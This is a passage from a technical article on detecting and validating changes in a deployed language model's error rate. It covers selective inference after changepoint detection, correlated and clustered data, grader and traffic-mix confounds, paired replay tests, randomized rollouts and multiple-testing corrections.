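A real shift in the error rate looks like correlation between days. Suppose the days are independent and the error rate steps up by 1.95 points halfway through the log. The step adds 1.95²/4 = 0.95 to the variance of the daily rates, and almost as much to the covariance between neighbouring days. Since the sampling variance is 1.19, the log shows a day-to-day correlation of

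0.95 / (0.95 + 1.19) = 0.44.

A team that fitted an AR(1) model to this log would calculate a standard error of about 0.96 points instead of 0.487. The selective p-value in the strong case would then be about 0.15, and the team would probably dismiss a real regression because of correlation that the regression itself had created.

Removing the reported shifts first can cause the opposite error. If the error rate wanders slowly, the detector reports each swing as one or more changepoints. Subtracting the mean of each segment then removes much of the correlation the team wanted to measure.

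A better source for estimating day-to-day correlation is an earlier period with no releases or known incidents. With 150 such days and no true correlation, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a value of 0.3 is unlikely to be chance. With 20 days, the standard deviation is 0.22, and 0.3 could easily be chance. A product that changes every few days may never have a long enough period without releases.

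Sampling noise can also hide how long the dependence lasts. A correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring days might fade to 0.09 and 0.03 over the next two days, as in an AR(1) process, or only to 0.27 and 0.24 if the true rate wanders slowly beneath a lot of independent sampling noise. In the second case, the dependence raises the standard error of a long-window mean by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.36. The standard error of the difference between adjacent ten-day windows changes much less, rising by a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.29, because slow wandering affects both windows similarly. The team should therefore look at correlations over at least two weeks, and it has another reason to prefer short windows.

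Running the detector on weekly rates avoids some of this modelling. The correlation between neighbouring weeks is only about 0.05 under the AR(1) pattern but 0.46 under the slower pattern, so weekly rates still need to be checked for correlation. A 200-day log also gives fewer than 30 weekly rates, and the detector can date a change only to the nearest week.

### A standard deviation that is unknown or changes

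The basic selective test treats σ as known, but Jewell and colleagues show that an estimate is good enough if it converges to the true value as the log grows. In their simulations, estimating σ from the differences between neighbouring values kept false positives under control and reduced power only slightly. Carrington and Fearnhead also found nearly uniform p-values when they used an estimated variance in series of 1,000 observations. An estimate from a 200-day log is less precise and can easily be 10% too low, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%, both for a planned test and for the selective test with a cut-off of 1.02 points.

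Hyun and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require σ. It adds the assumption that the true mean is exactly constant between the reported changepoints, and it conditions on the sum of the squared observations. In their DNA example, it came closer than the other selective test to confirming the false changepoint. Assuming a constant mean is risky for production logs, where the error rate may vary between changepoints.

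The standard deviation can also change partway through a log. If a large customer arrives on 1 May, clustering can make the daily rates noisier without changing the average error rate. A detector that assumes constant noise will then report too many changes after 1 May and may miss real ones before that date.

*Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance* (Carrington and Fearnhead, 2024) simulates a related problem, using series of 400 observations in which only the variance changes. One detector applies the CUSUM statistic to the squared observations, although the noise in those squares isn't constant. When the variance changed from 0.25 to 1, this detector located the change in about 1% of runs, while a detector designed for changes in variance located it in 91%.

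Their selective test for a change in variance could help a team check whether its noise has changed. The statistic is the earlier window's share of the total squared deviation in the two windows. If the variance is constant, this share follows a beta distribution centred on one half, Beta(h/2, h/2), and conditioning on the detection truncates it. Even for a planned test with ten-day windows, the share must be below 0.21 or above 0.79 to be significant, which means the standard deviation in one window must appear almost twice as large as in the other. With 50-day windows, an apparent difference of about a third is enough. The test assumes a known, constant mean and independent observations, so the team should use it on stretches where the error rate itself is stable. The paper leaves changing means and autocorrelation to future work.

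### Noise with heavy tails

Daily error rates based on 400 audits have almost normal tails if sampling noise is the only source of variation. Outages and other incidents add a few extreme days, and the evidence on how well selective tests perform with such days in the data is mixed.

Hyun and colleagues built realistic test data from one human chromosome. They fitted a single change in mean, found that the residuals had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and added three kinds of noise to the fitted means. When the null hypothesis was true, the selective p-values were uniform with normal noise but too small with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, and with noise drawn from the residuals.

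The paper also tries two versions of resampling to repair the test. The first measures residuals from the overall mean and usually restores validity, but any real change inflates the residuals and makes the test too conservative. The second measures residuals from a fitted series of steps and gave nearly uniform p-values with about 100 observations. The paper warns that the second version is "not valid in general", because a fit with too many steps makes the residuals too small.

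Carrington and Fearnhead's p-values, by contrast, stayed close to uniform when the noise was heavy-tailed, whether it followed a Laplace distribution or a t-distribution with 5 or 10 degrees of freedom. The results may conflict because the segments differed in length, since an average over many observations is closer to normal than an average over a few. The tests also condition on different amounts of information, so they depend on different parts of the tail.

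Neither experiment includes correlated observations, so neither shows that the tests are robust to dependence. Averaging over a longer window improves the normal approximation but doesn't correct a standard error that ignores correlation.

### Weekly cycles

Many products have different users at weekends. Suppose the error rate is 4% on weekdays and 7% at weekends, with 400 audits every day. If the later window starts on a Tuesday, the ten days before it include four weekend days and the ten days after it include two. The error rate then appears to fall by 0.6 points although neither rate has changed. A planned test would give a significant difference 23% of the time.

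Windows of 7 or 14 days avoid this because each contains every weekday equally often. If nothing else affects the noise, the smallest significant rise in a planned test is 1.14 points with 7-day windows and 0.81 with 14-day windows. The selective test also remains valid with these windows, even if the team doesn't model the cycle. Duy and colleagues note that their test doesn't assume a constant true mean between changepoints. The basic test with fixed windows doesn't either, because its null hypothesis is only that the two averages are equal.

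Carrington and Fearnhead's method of redrawing the scatter inside the windows assumes that the true rate is flat there, so it would erase the weekly pattern. The shuffling test makes the same assumption, so the team should swap outcomes only between days that fall on the same weekday. To estimate σ for any of these tests, the team can compare each day with the same weekday a week earlier, because differences between consecutive days include the jumps into and out of the weekend.

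The team can also subtract the usual weekly pattern before running the detector, so that it doesn't report ordinary weekends as changes. The team should estimate this pattern from an earlier part of the log. With 20 earlier weeks, the estimated gap between weekends and weekdays has a standard error of about 0.2 points. In the ten-day comparison above, that uncertainty would add an error of only 0.04 points to the estimated shift. Holidays and school terms are harder to adjust for, because the team needs several years of data to learn how they usually affect the error rate.

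Sometimes the cycle itself changes, for example when a business customer leaves and weekdays begin to look like weekends. A change in the average rate may then be the wrong thing to test. *Change Point Detection in the Frequency Domain with Statistical Reliability* (2025) calculates selective p-values for changes in the frequency content of a series, including the strength of its cycles. The principle is the same as for a change in mean, but the test statistic follows a truncated chi distribution instead of a truncated normal one.

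### Slow drift

A slow change in the mix of requests, or in how strictly the grader marks them, can move the error rate gradually. Suppose the rate climbs by 0.02 percentage points a day, from 3% to 7% over the 200 days. A detector designed for jumps will approximate this slope with a series of steps. The dates of the steps depend mostly on noise, but each step will look like a changepoint that needs an explanation.

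A test between neighbouring changepoints will tend to confirm these steps. If the neighbours are 60 days away on each side, the average error rate rises by 1.2 points from one segment to the next. With a standard error of 0.2 points, that is six standard errors. The p-value can be tiny and still valid because the two averages differ, but it would be a mistake to conclude that something happened on the reported date.

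Fixed ten-day windows mostly avoid this problem. The same slope produces an expected difference of only 0.2 points between them, and a test at the 5% level rejects about 7% of the time. For steeper slopes, the team can test for a jump on top of a straight-line trend by changing the weights in ν so that a straight line adds nothing to the shift. The selective test allows these weights, but the standard error doubles. In a planned test, the smallest significant jump rises from 0.96 to 1.92 points with ten-day windows, and it is 1.35 points with 20-day windows.

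Real drift seldom follows a straight line. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) models it as a random walk, in which the mean moves up or down by a small random amount at each step, and adds AR(1) noise. Romano and colleagues warn that detectors that assume a constant mean and independent noise can report far too many changes in such data. Their detector, DeCAFS, looks for abrupt jumps amid the drift and noise, and they report that it has more power to detect them than existing methods.

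DeCAFS improves the detection, but the dates it reports still need a valid test. The team can use the selective test for correlated days and include the random walk in Σ. A small p-value then means that the shift is larger than ordinary wandering would explain. If the daily steps have a standard deviation of η (eta), the random walk adds

η² × (2h² + 1) / (3h)

to the variance of the difference between two windows of h days. This term grows with h, while the variance from sampling shrinks. With steps of 0.2 points a day and 400 independent audits, the standard error is 0.78 points for five-day windows, 0.71 for ten-day windows and 0.81 for 20-day windows. Beyond about ten days, a longer window makes a sudden jump harder to confirm.

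## Finding out whether the model, the traffic or the grader changed

If a team has recorded its detector, allowed for clustered users and correlated days, and still has a small p-value, it can conclude that the recorded error rate changed. But the update may not be the cause, because the recorded rate also depends on what users ask and how the grader marks the answers.

### More difficult requests

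Suppose 90% of requests are routine, with an error rate of 4%, and the other 10% are difficult, with an error rate of 14%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%. Then a new customer arrives and the difficult share doubles to 20%. The overall rate rises to 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%, although the model's error rate on each kind of request is unchanged. The null hypothesis of an unchanged overall error rate is false, so a valid test that rejects it is correct. With the running example's ten-day windows, a planned test would reject it about half the time, and auditing more requests would make rejection more likely.

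The team can remove this effect by reweighting both windows to one fixed mix. It calculates the error rate for each type of request separately and averages these rates with the same weights before and after:

reweighted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the error rate for the first type in that window, and w₁ is that type's share of traffic in a reference period. With weights of 90% and 10%, both windows have a weighted average error rate of 5%. In this example, the correction barely changes the standard error of the difference, which is 0.48 percentage points, because each type has hundreds of audits in each window.

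Reweighting loses much more precision when a request type nearly disappears. If difficult requests fell from 10% of traffic to 0.5%, the later window would contain only 20 of them, and giving those 20 a weight of 10% would raise the standard error to 0.89 points. A type that didn't exist before the update has no earlier error rate to compare with. Reweighting also can't correct for differences that the team hasn't recorded, such as routine requests becoming longer. The team should choose the types in advance, since trying several groupings until the rise disappears is another search through the data.

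The update can also change the mix of requests. If the model gets worse at difficult requests and users resend the ones that failed, the difficult share rises, and reweighting removes part of the update's harm from the estimate.

Refusal rates are especially sensitive to the mix of requests, because a model that works as intended declines most harmful requests and few others. Suppose it declines 80% of harmful requests and 1% of ordinary ones. If the harmful share of traffic rises from 1% to 2%, the refusal rate goes from 1.79% to 2.58% with no change in the model. Worse, a shift in traffic can hide a fault. If the harmful share then falls back to 1% while the model starts to decline 1.8% of ordinary requests, the total stays at 2.58%, and a detector that monitors only the total will not raise an alarm. The team should therefore track refusal rates separately for harmful and ordinary requests.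 Whoever sorts requests into these two groups should see only the request, since a refusal can make a harmless question look harmful.

### A stricter grader

A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong responses that it marks as wrong. Its specificity is the share of correct responses that it passes. (Papers that treat a correct response as the positive case swap the two terms.) If the true error rate is p, then

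recorded rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

With a true rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the recorded rate is 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4%. If the grader's provider updates it and its specificity falls to 97%, the recorded rate becomes 4.5% + 2.85% = 7.35%. The rise is 0.95 points because 95% of the responses are correct and the updated grader wrongly marks an extra 1% of them as errors. A one-point fall in sensitivity would lower the recorded rate by only 0.05 points, since only 5% of the responses are errors.

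If the stricter grader and the new mix of requests start at the same time, the recorded error rate rises from 6.4% to 8.22% even though the model hasn't changed. That rise of 1.82 points is almost as large as the one in the strong case of the running example.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

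Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labelled, and their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

In the example, the formula returns 5% for both windows if the team uses each window's own specificity. If the team keeps using the old 98%, the formula returns 6.08% for the later window, so the correction increases the false rise from 0.95 points to 1.08. This happens because the formula divides by 0.88, and a smaller denominator would magnify any mistake about the grader even more.

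In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, but one grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of human labels made the error larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the grader error rates estimated from one model's answers didn't apply to the other's.

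If a team updates its model and the new version writes in a different style, the grader may make more mistakes even though nobody has changed it. A change in traffic can have this effect too. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader that checked whether recommended items existed made mistakes on 2.3% of films, 7.5% of Yelp listings and 21.8% of Amazon products.

### Regrading with a frozen grader

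To find out whether the grader changed, the team can run its old and new versions on the same stored responses. In the example, the new version would mark about 38 more of every 4,000 as wrong. Because the responses are the same, the model and the traffic can't explain the difference. The team can then regrade a sample from both windows with one frozen version, meaning the same model, instructions and settings, and use those grades for the test.

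The grader is difficult to freeze if it is another company's model, which may change without a change of name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) describes a cheap way to check for changes by repeatedly requesting a single token (a word or part of one) and tracking the probabilities the model assigns to it. This can detect one step of further training. The check can't show whether the grades got stricter, so the team should also keep a fixed set of responses and regrade it regularly.

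Freezing the grader doesn't solve the problem of a new response style, so the comparison also needs human labels from both windows. People should label a random sample without seeing the date, the version or the grader's verdict. The recommender study's form showed people the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their labels toward it.

The number of labels needed is large when errors are rare. Suppose the grader marks 4,000 responses in each window and people label another 1,000. The standard error of the difference between the windows depends on how the team combines them:

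| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.98 points |
| Correction formula, with specificity and sensitivity estimated in each window | 0.99 points |
| Human labels plus the grader's verdicts, weighted as in prediction-powered monitoring | 0.70 points |

The correction formula is no better than ignoring the grader. Most of its noise comes from the specificity, which even 950 correct responses estimate only to within about half a point. Smaller samples are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrates its grader on 164 pairs of review comments, where the grader correctly labelled 91 of the 94 negatives, and applies the result to 65,704 pairs. A specificity based on 94 labels has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a fall from 98% to 97% would be too small to detect. In the recommender study, one specificity was based on three labels, and three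 of the four error rates corrected with it were below zero.

Fiedler also finds that combining the two sources separately for each model works best, and recommends reporting the formula's denominator for each model as a warning sign. This diagnostic is too imprecise for a rare error, because the denominator moves only from 0.88 to 0.87 in the example, while its standard error with 1,000 labels per window is about 0.04. The team should look at the specificity directly.

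Human labellers make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a grader's estimated error rates then measure its agreement with the labellers rather than its correctness. If the labellers wrongly fail 1% of correct responses, the grader's apparent sensitivity drops from 90% to 76%. A new group of labellers could therefore make an unchanged grader look much worse.

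### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

A well-known dispute about a model's decline depended on both the choice of questions and the grading. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on fixed sets of questions. In the first version of their paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

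All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the original paper had not shown a loss of ability.

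Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. The two sets of results imply that the March version got about 70% of the composites right, which is better than the critique suggests. The revised paper included composites with a factor below 30, which the critique had left out, so many of its composites were easy.

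These figures also allow a calculation of what GPT-4 would have scored on other mixes.

| Share of primes in the questions | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the first paper | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50%, as in the revised paper | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 11%, the natural share between 1,000 and 20,000 | about 73% | about 89% |

With numbers drawn at random from that range, the same two versions would have shown an improvement of 16 points, even though the June version would still have been useless for finding primes. The overall score means little here without the separate rates for primes and composites.

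The coding result depended on how the answers were graded. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems straight to the checker of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. It accepted 52% of the March version's solutions and 10% of the June version's. The checker hadn't changed, but the June version put formatting marks around its code that stopped the code from running, so the checker rejected correct programs. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70%, against 52% for March.

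Chen and colleagues still count the formatting as a fault, since the prompt had asked for code only. This is reasonable because software that ran the output directly would have broken, though a person copying the code would hardly have noticed. A team has to decide whether its error rate should include such faults, preferably before an alarm occurs.

The result for refusals is stronger. People labelled every response to the same 100 sensitive questions, and the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, and it can't be due to a change in the questions or in an automated grader.

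### Running both versions on the same prompts

A team that still has the old version can check whether the model changed by running both versions on the same random sample of stored prompts and grading all the answers together in random order. This keeps the traffic and the grader the same for both versions. The team should generate new answers from both, because the stored answers from the flagged days are the ones that raised the alarm.

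*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to predict how a new model will behave before it is released. The method takes real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening turns, and has the new model write only the next response. After the release, the same measurements on live traffic show how accurate the predictions were.

Running both versions on the same prompts also makes the test more sensitive. Most prompts are easy for both versions or hard for both, and only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. The standard test for such paired results is McNemar's (1947). *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to detect declines in language models.

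Let b be the number of prompts that only the old version gets right, and c the number that only the new version gets right. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses. This test is exact for any number of prompts, and it is one-sided because it tests only for declines.

Suppose a team replays 4,000 prompts and the versions disagree on 161 of them. Only the new version is wrong on 105 (b), and only the old version is wrong on 56 (c). The new version makes 49 more errors, the same 1.22-point rise as in the weak case. The one-sided p-value is the chance of 105 or more heads in 161 fair coin tosses, about 0.00007. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would have given 0.006.

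The standard error of the difference is √(f/N), where f is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree and N is the number of prompts. Here it is 0.32 points instead of 0.487. If f is 4%, the team needs about 1,700 prompts to detect a true rise of 1.2 points with 80% power, and about 27,000 to detect a rise of 0.3 points. With separate prompts for each version, detecting the 1.2-point rise would take about 4,500 per version. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that researchers comparing full models with compressed ones routinely use too few questions and should state the smallest effect they could have detected.

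Prompts on which the versions agree use compute but add no information. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions where the result never changed. Dropping these nearly halved the set and kept 86% to 89% of the disagreements in two later comparisons. The remaining questions can't be used to estimate the model's ordinary error rate, because they over-represent borderline cases.

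### Combining several tasks

An update may harm only one kind of task. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine results across tasks:

- The pooled test adds up b and c over all the tasks and treats them as one.
- The max-drop test takes the task with the largest standardised decline, and compares it with the largest decline in simulated coin tosses for every task. This accounts for the search over tasks.
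- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values by adding their logarithms.

The simulations covered between one and 20 tasks, with 1,000 runs for each setting. When nothing had changed, each test gave false positives about 5% of the time or less. The pooled test was best at detecting a decline spread evenly over all tasks, the max-drop test was best at detecting a decline in only one task, and Fisher's method ranked between them.

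Kübler and colleagues then flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule guarantees only that the false positive rate is at most 15%, though the rate in their simulations was lower. A team that wants to guarantee a rate of at most 5% can use a threshold of 0.0167 for each test.

### How small a decline the test can find

Kübler and colleagues applied the tests to open models from Meta and Mistral, using up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Most of the changes were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run.

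The first four changes should in theory have had no effect: a rerun, different serving software, one graphics processor instead of eight, and a different type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers still switched between right and wrong, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. None of the four changes had an effect close to statistical significance. The table shows the rerun and a selection of the quantised models.

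| Model and change | Fall in accuracy | Answers that switched | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, rerun | −0.02 points | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | −0.04 points | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights only | 0.11 points | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 points | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
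| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 points | 4.2% | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 points | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |

The paper's main claim is that the tests can confirm a fall of 0.3 points, the size of the fall for the 70B model with an 8-bit cache. The fall of 0.11 points also meets the paper's own rule for confirming a fall, but that result depends mostly on one benchmark, GPQA, where 17 answers got worse and four got better.

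Both results are weak after correction for the number of tests. The main experiments cover 13 compressed models with three tests each, and a Bonferroni correction for 39 tests requires a p-value below 0.0013. The smallest fall that meets this threshold is 0.61 points. A team testing a single update would correct for only three tests, but the fall of 0.29 points still doesn't meet the resulting threshold of 0.0167.

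The second and last rows show why a team shouldn't rely on the share of switched answers to detect a loss of accuracy. That share was almost the same for both models, yet one lost 0.79 points of accuracy and the other lost nothing. The largest fall in accuracy, 39 points in a 4-bit version of the 70B model, apparently came from a bug in the serving software, since the same model did far better in other software.

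Many models give different answers to the same prompt, so teams often run each prompt several times. Counting each run as a separate prompt would be a mistake, because repeating identical answers could make the p-value arbitrarily small. Kübler and colleagues average the runs for each prompt, take the difference between the versions, and compare the mean difference with the means obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. If several prompts come from one user, the team should flip the signs of that user's differences together.

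### Faults that replay misses

A replay tests only the parts of the system that the team reruns. If it generates one response per conversation, it can't show how users would react to that response, or whether a small early mistake would cause more errors in later turns. The opening turns also come from conversations with the old version, and the new version might have led users to say different things.

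Replaying prompts can miss real problems, as two of Anthropic's faults from spring 2026 illustrate. Anthropic found that its API, through which other companies' software reaches the models, was unaffected, so replaying prompts through it would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code was getting worse. A replay also normally has no hour-long pauses, so it would have missed the bug that affected idle sessions.

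The faults of August 2025 were in the infrastructure. The first sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers, and some were affected much more because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same place. A second fault, on one type of server, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

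The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the processors. It sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word, but only with certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. It also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. A replay on a quiet test server might never have triggered the fault.

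Anthropic ran benchmarks and released changes to small "canary" groups first, but the benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which would hinder any replay of stored prompts. The company has since said it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems. For a replay, this means sending the prompts through the same routing and servers as real requests, at both busy and quiet times.

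### Assigning live traffic at random

The most convincing way to isolate an update's effect is to give the update to a random share of users while the rest keep the old version. Both groups send requests on the same days, so a new customer, a holiday or a stricter grader affects both about equally. The comparison also includes long conversations and the surrounding software, which a replay may leave out.

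Random assignment distinguishes this from an ordinary canary release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back if quality drops. That limits the harm, but if the first users are employees or volunteers, their error rate may differ for reasons unrelated to the update. The period is also short, so a team that audits 400 requests a day in proportion to traffic would grade at most 80 from the canary group and expect about four errors. The standard error would be 2.4 points, too large for the team to detect even the strong case reliably.

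The team can fix this by auditing the small group more heavily. At 100,000 requests a day, even a 5% group sends 5,000, so the team can grade 4,000 from each group in a day, which lowers the standard error to 0.487 points. Sampling over several days would be better, to cover both weekdays and weekends.

The team should assign each user, not each request, to a version so that nobody switches in the middle of a conversation, and should calculate the standard error by user. As in a clinical trial, it can then also use an ordinary randomisation test, which remains valid when errors cluster in time.

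The new version's style may still mislead the grader, so people should label a sample from each group. If the new version runs on different servers, any fault in those servers will also affect the comparison. If the two versions share servers, an update that overloads them can harm both groups, and the difference between the groups may not show its effect. A routing fault like the one in August 2025 could also raise the error rate equally in both groups. The difference between them would then stay near zero while the overall rate climbed, and the team would know to look for the cause in something the two versions share.

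## From a test result to a decision about the update

After a test has confirmed a rise in the error rate and the team has ruled out the traffic and the grader as causes, the team still has to decide what to do about the update. The decision depends on how large the rise is, how likely the alarm is to be real, and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### Correcting the size of the shift

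The detector overestimates small rises much more than large ones. In the running example, with the cut-off at 1.02 points, a true rise of 0.5 points appears on average as about 1.3 points in the logs where the detector reports a rise. A true rise of 1.95 points appears as 1.98, because nearly every log passes the cut-off.

Economists have the same problem when they estimate the date of a break in a series and then the effect of the break. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2020), in *Inference After Estimation of Breaks*, warn that ignoring the uncertainty about the date can give severely biased results. The remedy is to use the truncated normal distribution behind the selective p-value, but to centre it on other values than zero. If the true shift is θ, the chance that a reported shift is at least as large as the observed one, x, is

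P(x, θ) = Φ((θ − x)/s) / [Φ((θ − 1.02)/s) + Φ((−1.02 − θ)/s)],

where s is the standard error of 0.487 points and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The numerator is the chance of a shift of x or more, and the denominator is the chance of passing the cut-off in either direction.

The team then finds the θ that makes this chance one half. In the weak case, where x is 1.22, that θ is 0.54 points. With that true rise, 16.3% of logs would pass the cut-off, and about half of those (8.1% of all logs) would show a rise of 1.22 or more. This estimate is median-unbiased: among logs where the detector reports the date, it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, develop estimators of this kind for the best of several policies or investment strategies. The values of θ that make the chance 2.5% and 97.5%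 bound a 95% confidence interval.

| | Raw rise | Naive 95% interval | Corrected rise | Selective 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak case | 1.22 points | 0.3 to 2.2 | 0.5 points | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| Strong case | 1.95 points | 1.0 to 2.9 | 1.9 points | 0.8 to 2.9 |

In the weak case, the correction removes more than half of the apparent rise. At 100,000 requests a day, the best estimate falls from 1,220 extra wrong answers a day to about 540, and the interval includes zero. In the strong case, the estimate hardly changes, and only the interval's lower limit is noticeably different.

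The calculation uses the same standard error as the test, so if the standard error is wrong, the calculation is too. If users are clustered and the true standard error is 0.680 points, the interval in the strong case runs from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The team also needs to find the whole truncation region, because stopping the search early can make an interval too short, although it is safe for a p-value.

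Near-ties between dates affect the estimate as badly as they affect the p-value. In the earlier example, one day's errors moved the cut-off to 1.90 points. If the same cut-off applied in both directions, the corrected rise in the strong case would be less than 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.5, which is too wide for the estimate to be of much use. A team in this position should take its estimate from a second sample of stored requests.

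### Intervals of infinite expected length

Some selective intervals are too wide to be useful. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018) prove in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that the expected length is infinite whenever the truncation region has an upper or a lower limit. If the region extends to infinity in both directions, the length is bounded. The region in the running example extends both ways because the detector reports large falls as well as large rises. Their formula implies that the example's 95% interval is at most about 3.0 points long, compared with 1.9 for the naive interval.

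Suppose instead that the monitor reports only rises, so the region starts at 1.02 points. The one-sided p-value in the weak case is still 0.34, but the interval now runs from −3.2 to 2.1 points. If the observed rise had been 1.05 points, the lower limit would have been −28 points, even though an error rate of 5% can't fall by more than five points.

The interval can be very long because a true value far below the cut-off would produce reported shifts bunched just above it. An observed shift just above the cut-off is therefore compatible with even implausibly low true values. Halving the distance to the cut-off roughly doubles the interval's length, and shifts very close to the cut-off are common enough to make the average length infinite. Most intervals are still finite and some are short, but in this example, if nothing has changed, about one alarm in ten would give an interval more than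 40 points long. The early tests that condition on the direction of the change have this problem, as does the live monitor whose truncation region ran only from 3.0 to 3.34 standard errors.

One remedy is to hide some information from the detector. *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2020) shows that the confidence interval's length is then always bounded, whatever the truncation region. If the detector sees a share δ of the audits and the interval uses all of them (data carving), the interval is less than 1/√(1 − δ) times as long as an ordinary one. When the detector sees half the audits, this upper bound is 2.7 points, which equals the length of the interval from a plain split, so carving always gives the shorter interval.

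If the team adds random noise to the detector's input instead, the factor is √(1 + σ²/τ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the daily rates and τ is the standard deviation of the noise. The limit is again 2.7 points if τ = σ, and rises to 9.7 points if τ = σ/5. Most intervals will be far below the limit, though, and Neufeld and colleagues cite evidence that very little noise shortens selective intervals drastically. The team has to set up either scheme before the alarm.

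A hybrid interval works afterwards. McCloskey (2020), in *Hybrid Confidence Intervals for Informative Uniform Asymptotic Inference After Model Selection*, combines a selective interval with a simultaneous one. For a 95% hybrid the steps are:

1. Compute a simultaneous interval with higher coverage, say 99.5%. With a Bonferroni correction over 181 dates, this is the observed rise plus or minus 2.04 points.
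2. Add to the selection event the condition that the true shift lies inside that interval.
3. Compute the selective interval under both conditions, at a slightly stricter level. The level is (0.05 − 0.005)/(1 − 0.005), or 4.5%, because the added condition may be false.

A hybrid interval can never extend beyond the simultaneous interval. For the monitor that reports only rises, it runs from −0.8 to 2.1 points in the weak case instead of from −3.2 to 2.1. In McCloskey's simulations, which used the lasso to choose variables for a regression, the 95th percentile of length for selective intervals was sometimes more than 34 times that for hybrid intervals. The hybrid interval loses the conditional guarantee, since it has 95% coverage only on average over the dates that the detector might have picked. That is a reasonable trade when the alternative is an interval that includes impossible values.

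### Several alarms at once

A team with 30 monitors may have ten alarms to judge at a half-yearly review. If none of the alarms is real, retesting each at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false confirmation. Holm's method limits that chance to 5%, whether or not some of the alarms are real. The team compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

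The 1995 Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the shifts the team confirms. The team sorts the m p-values in ascending order, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and confirms the shifts with the first k p-values. Suppose the five smallest of the ten p-values are as follows and the rest lie between 0.11 and 0.89.

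| Rank | Selective p | Limit under Holm | Limit under Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0017 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

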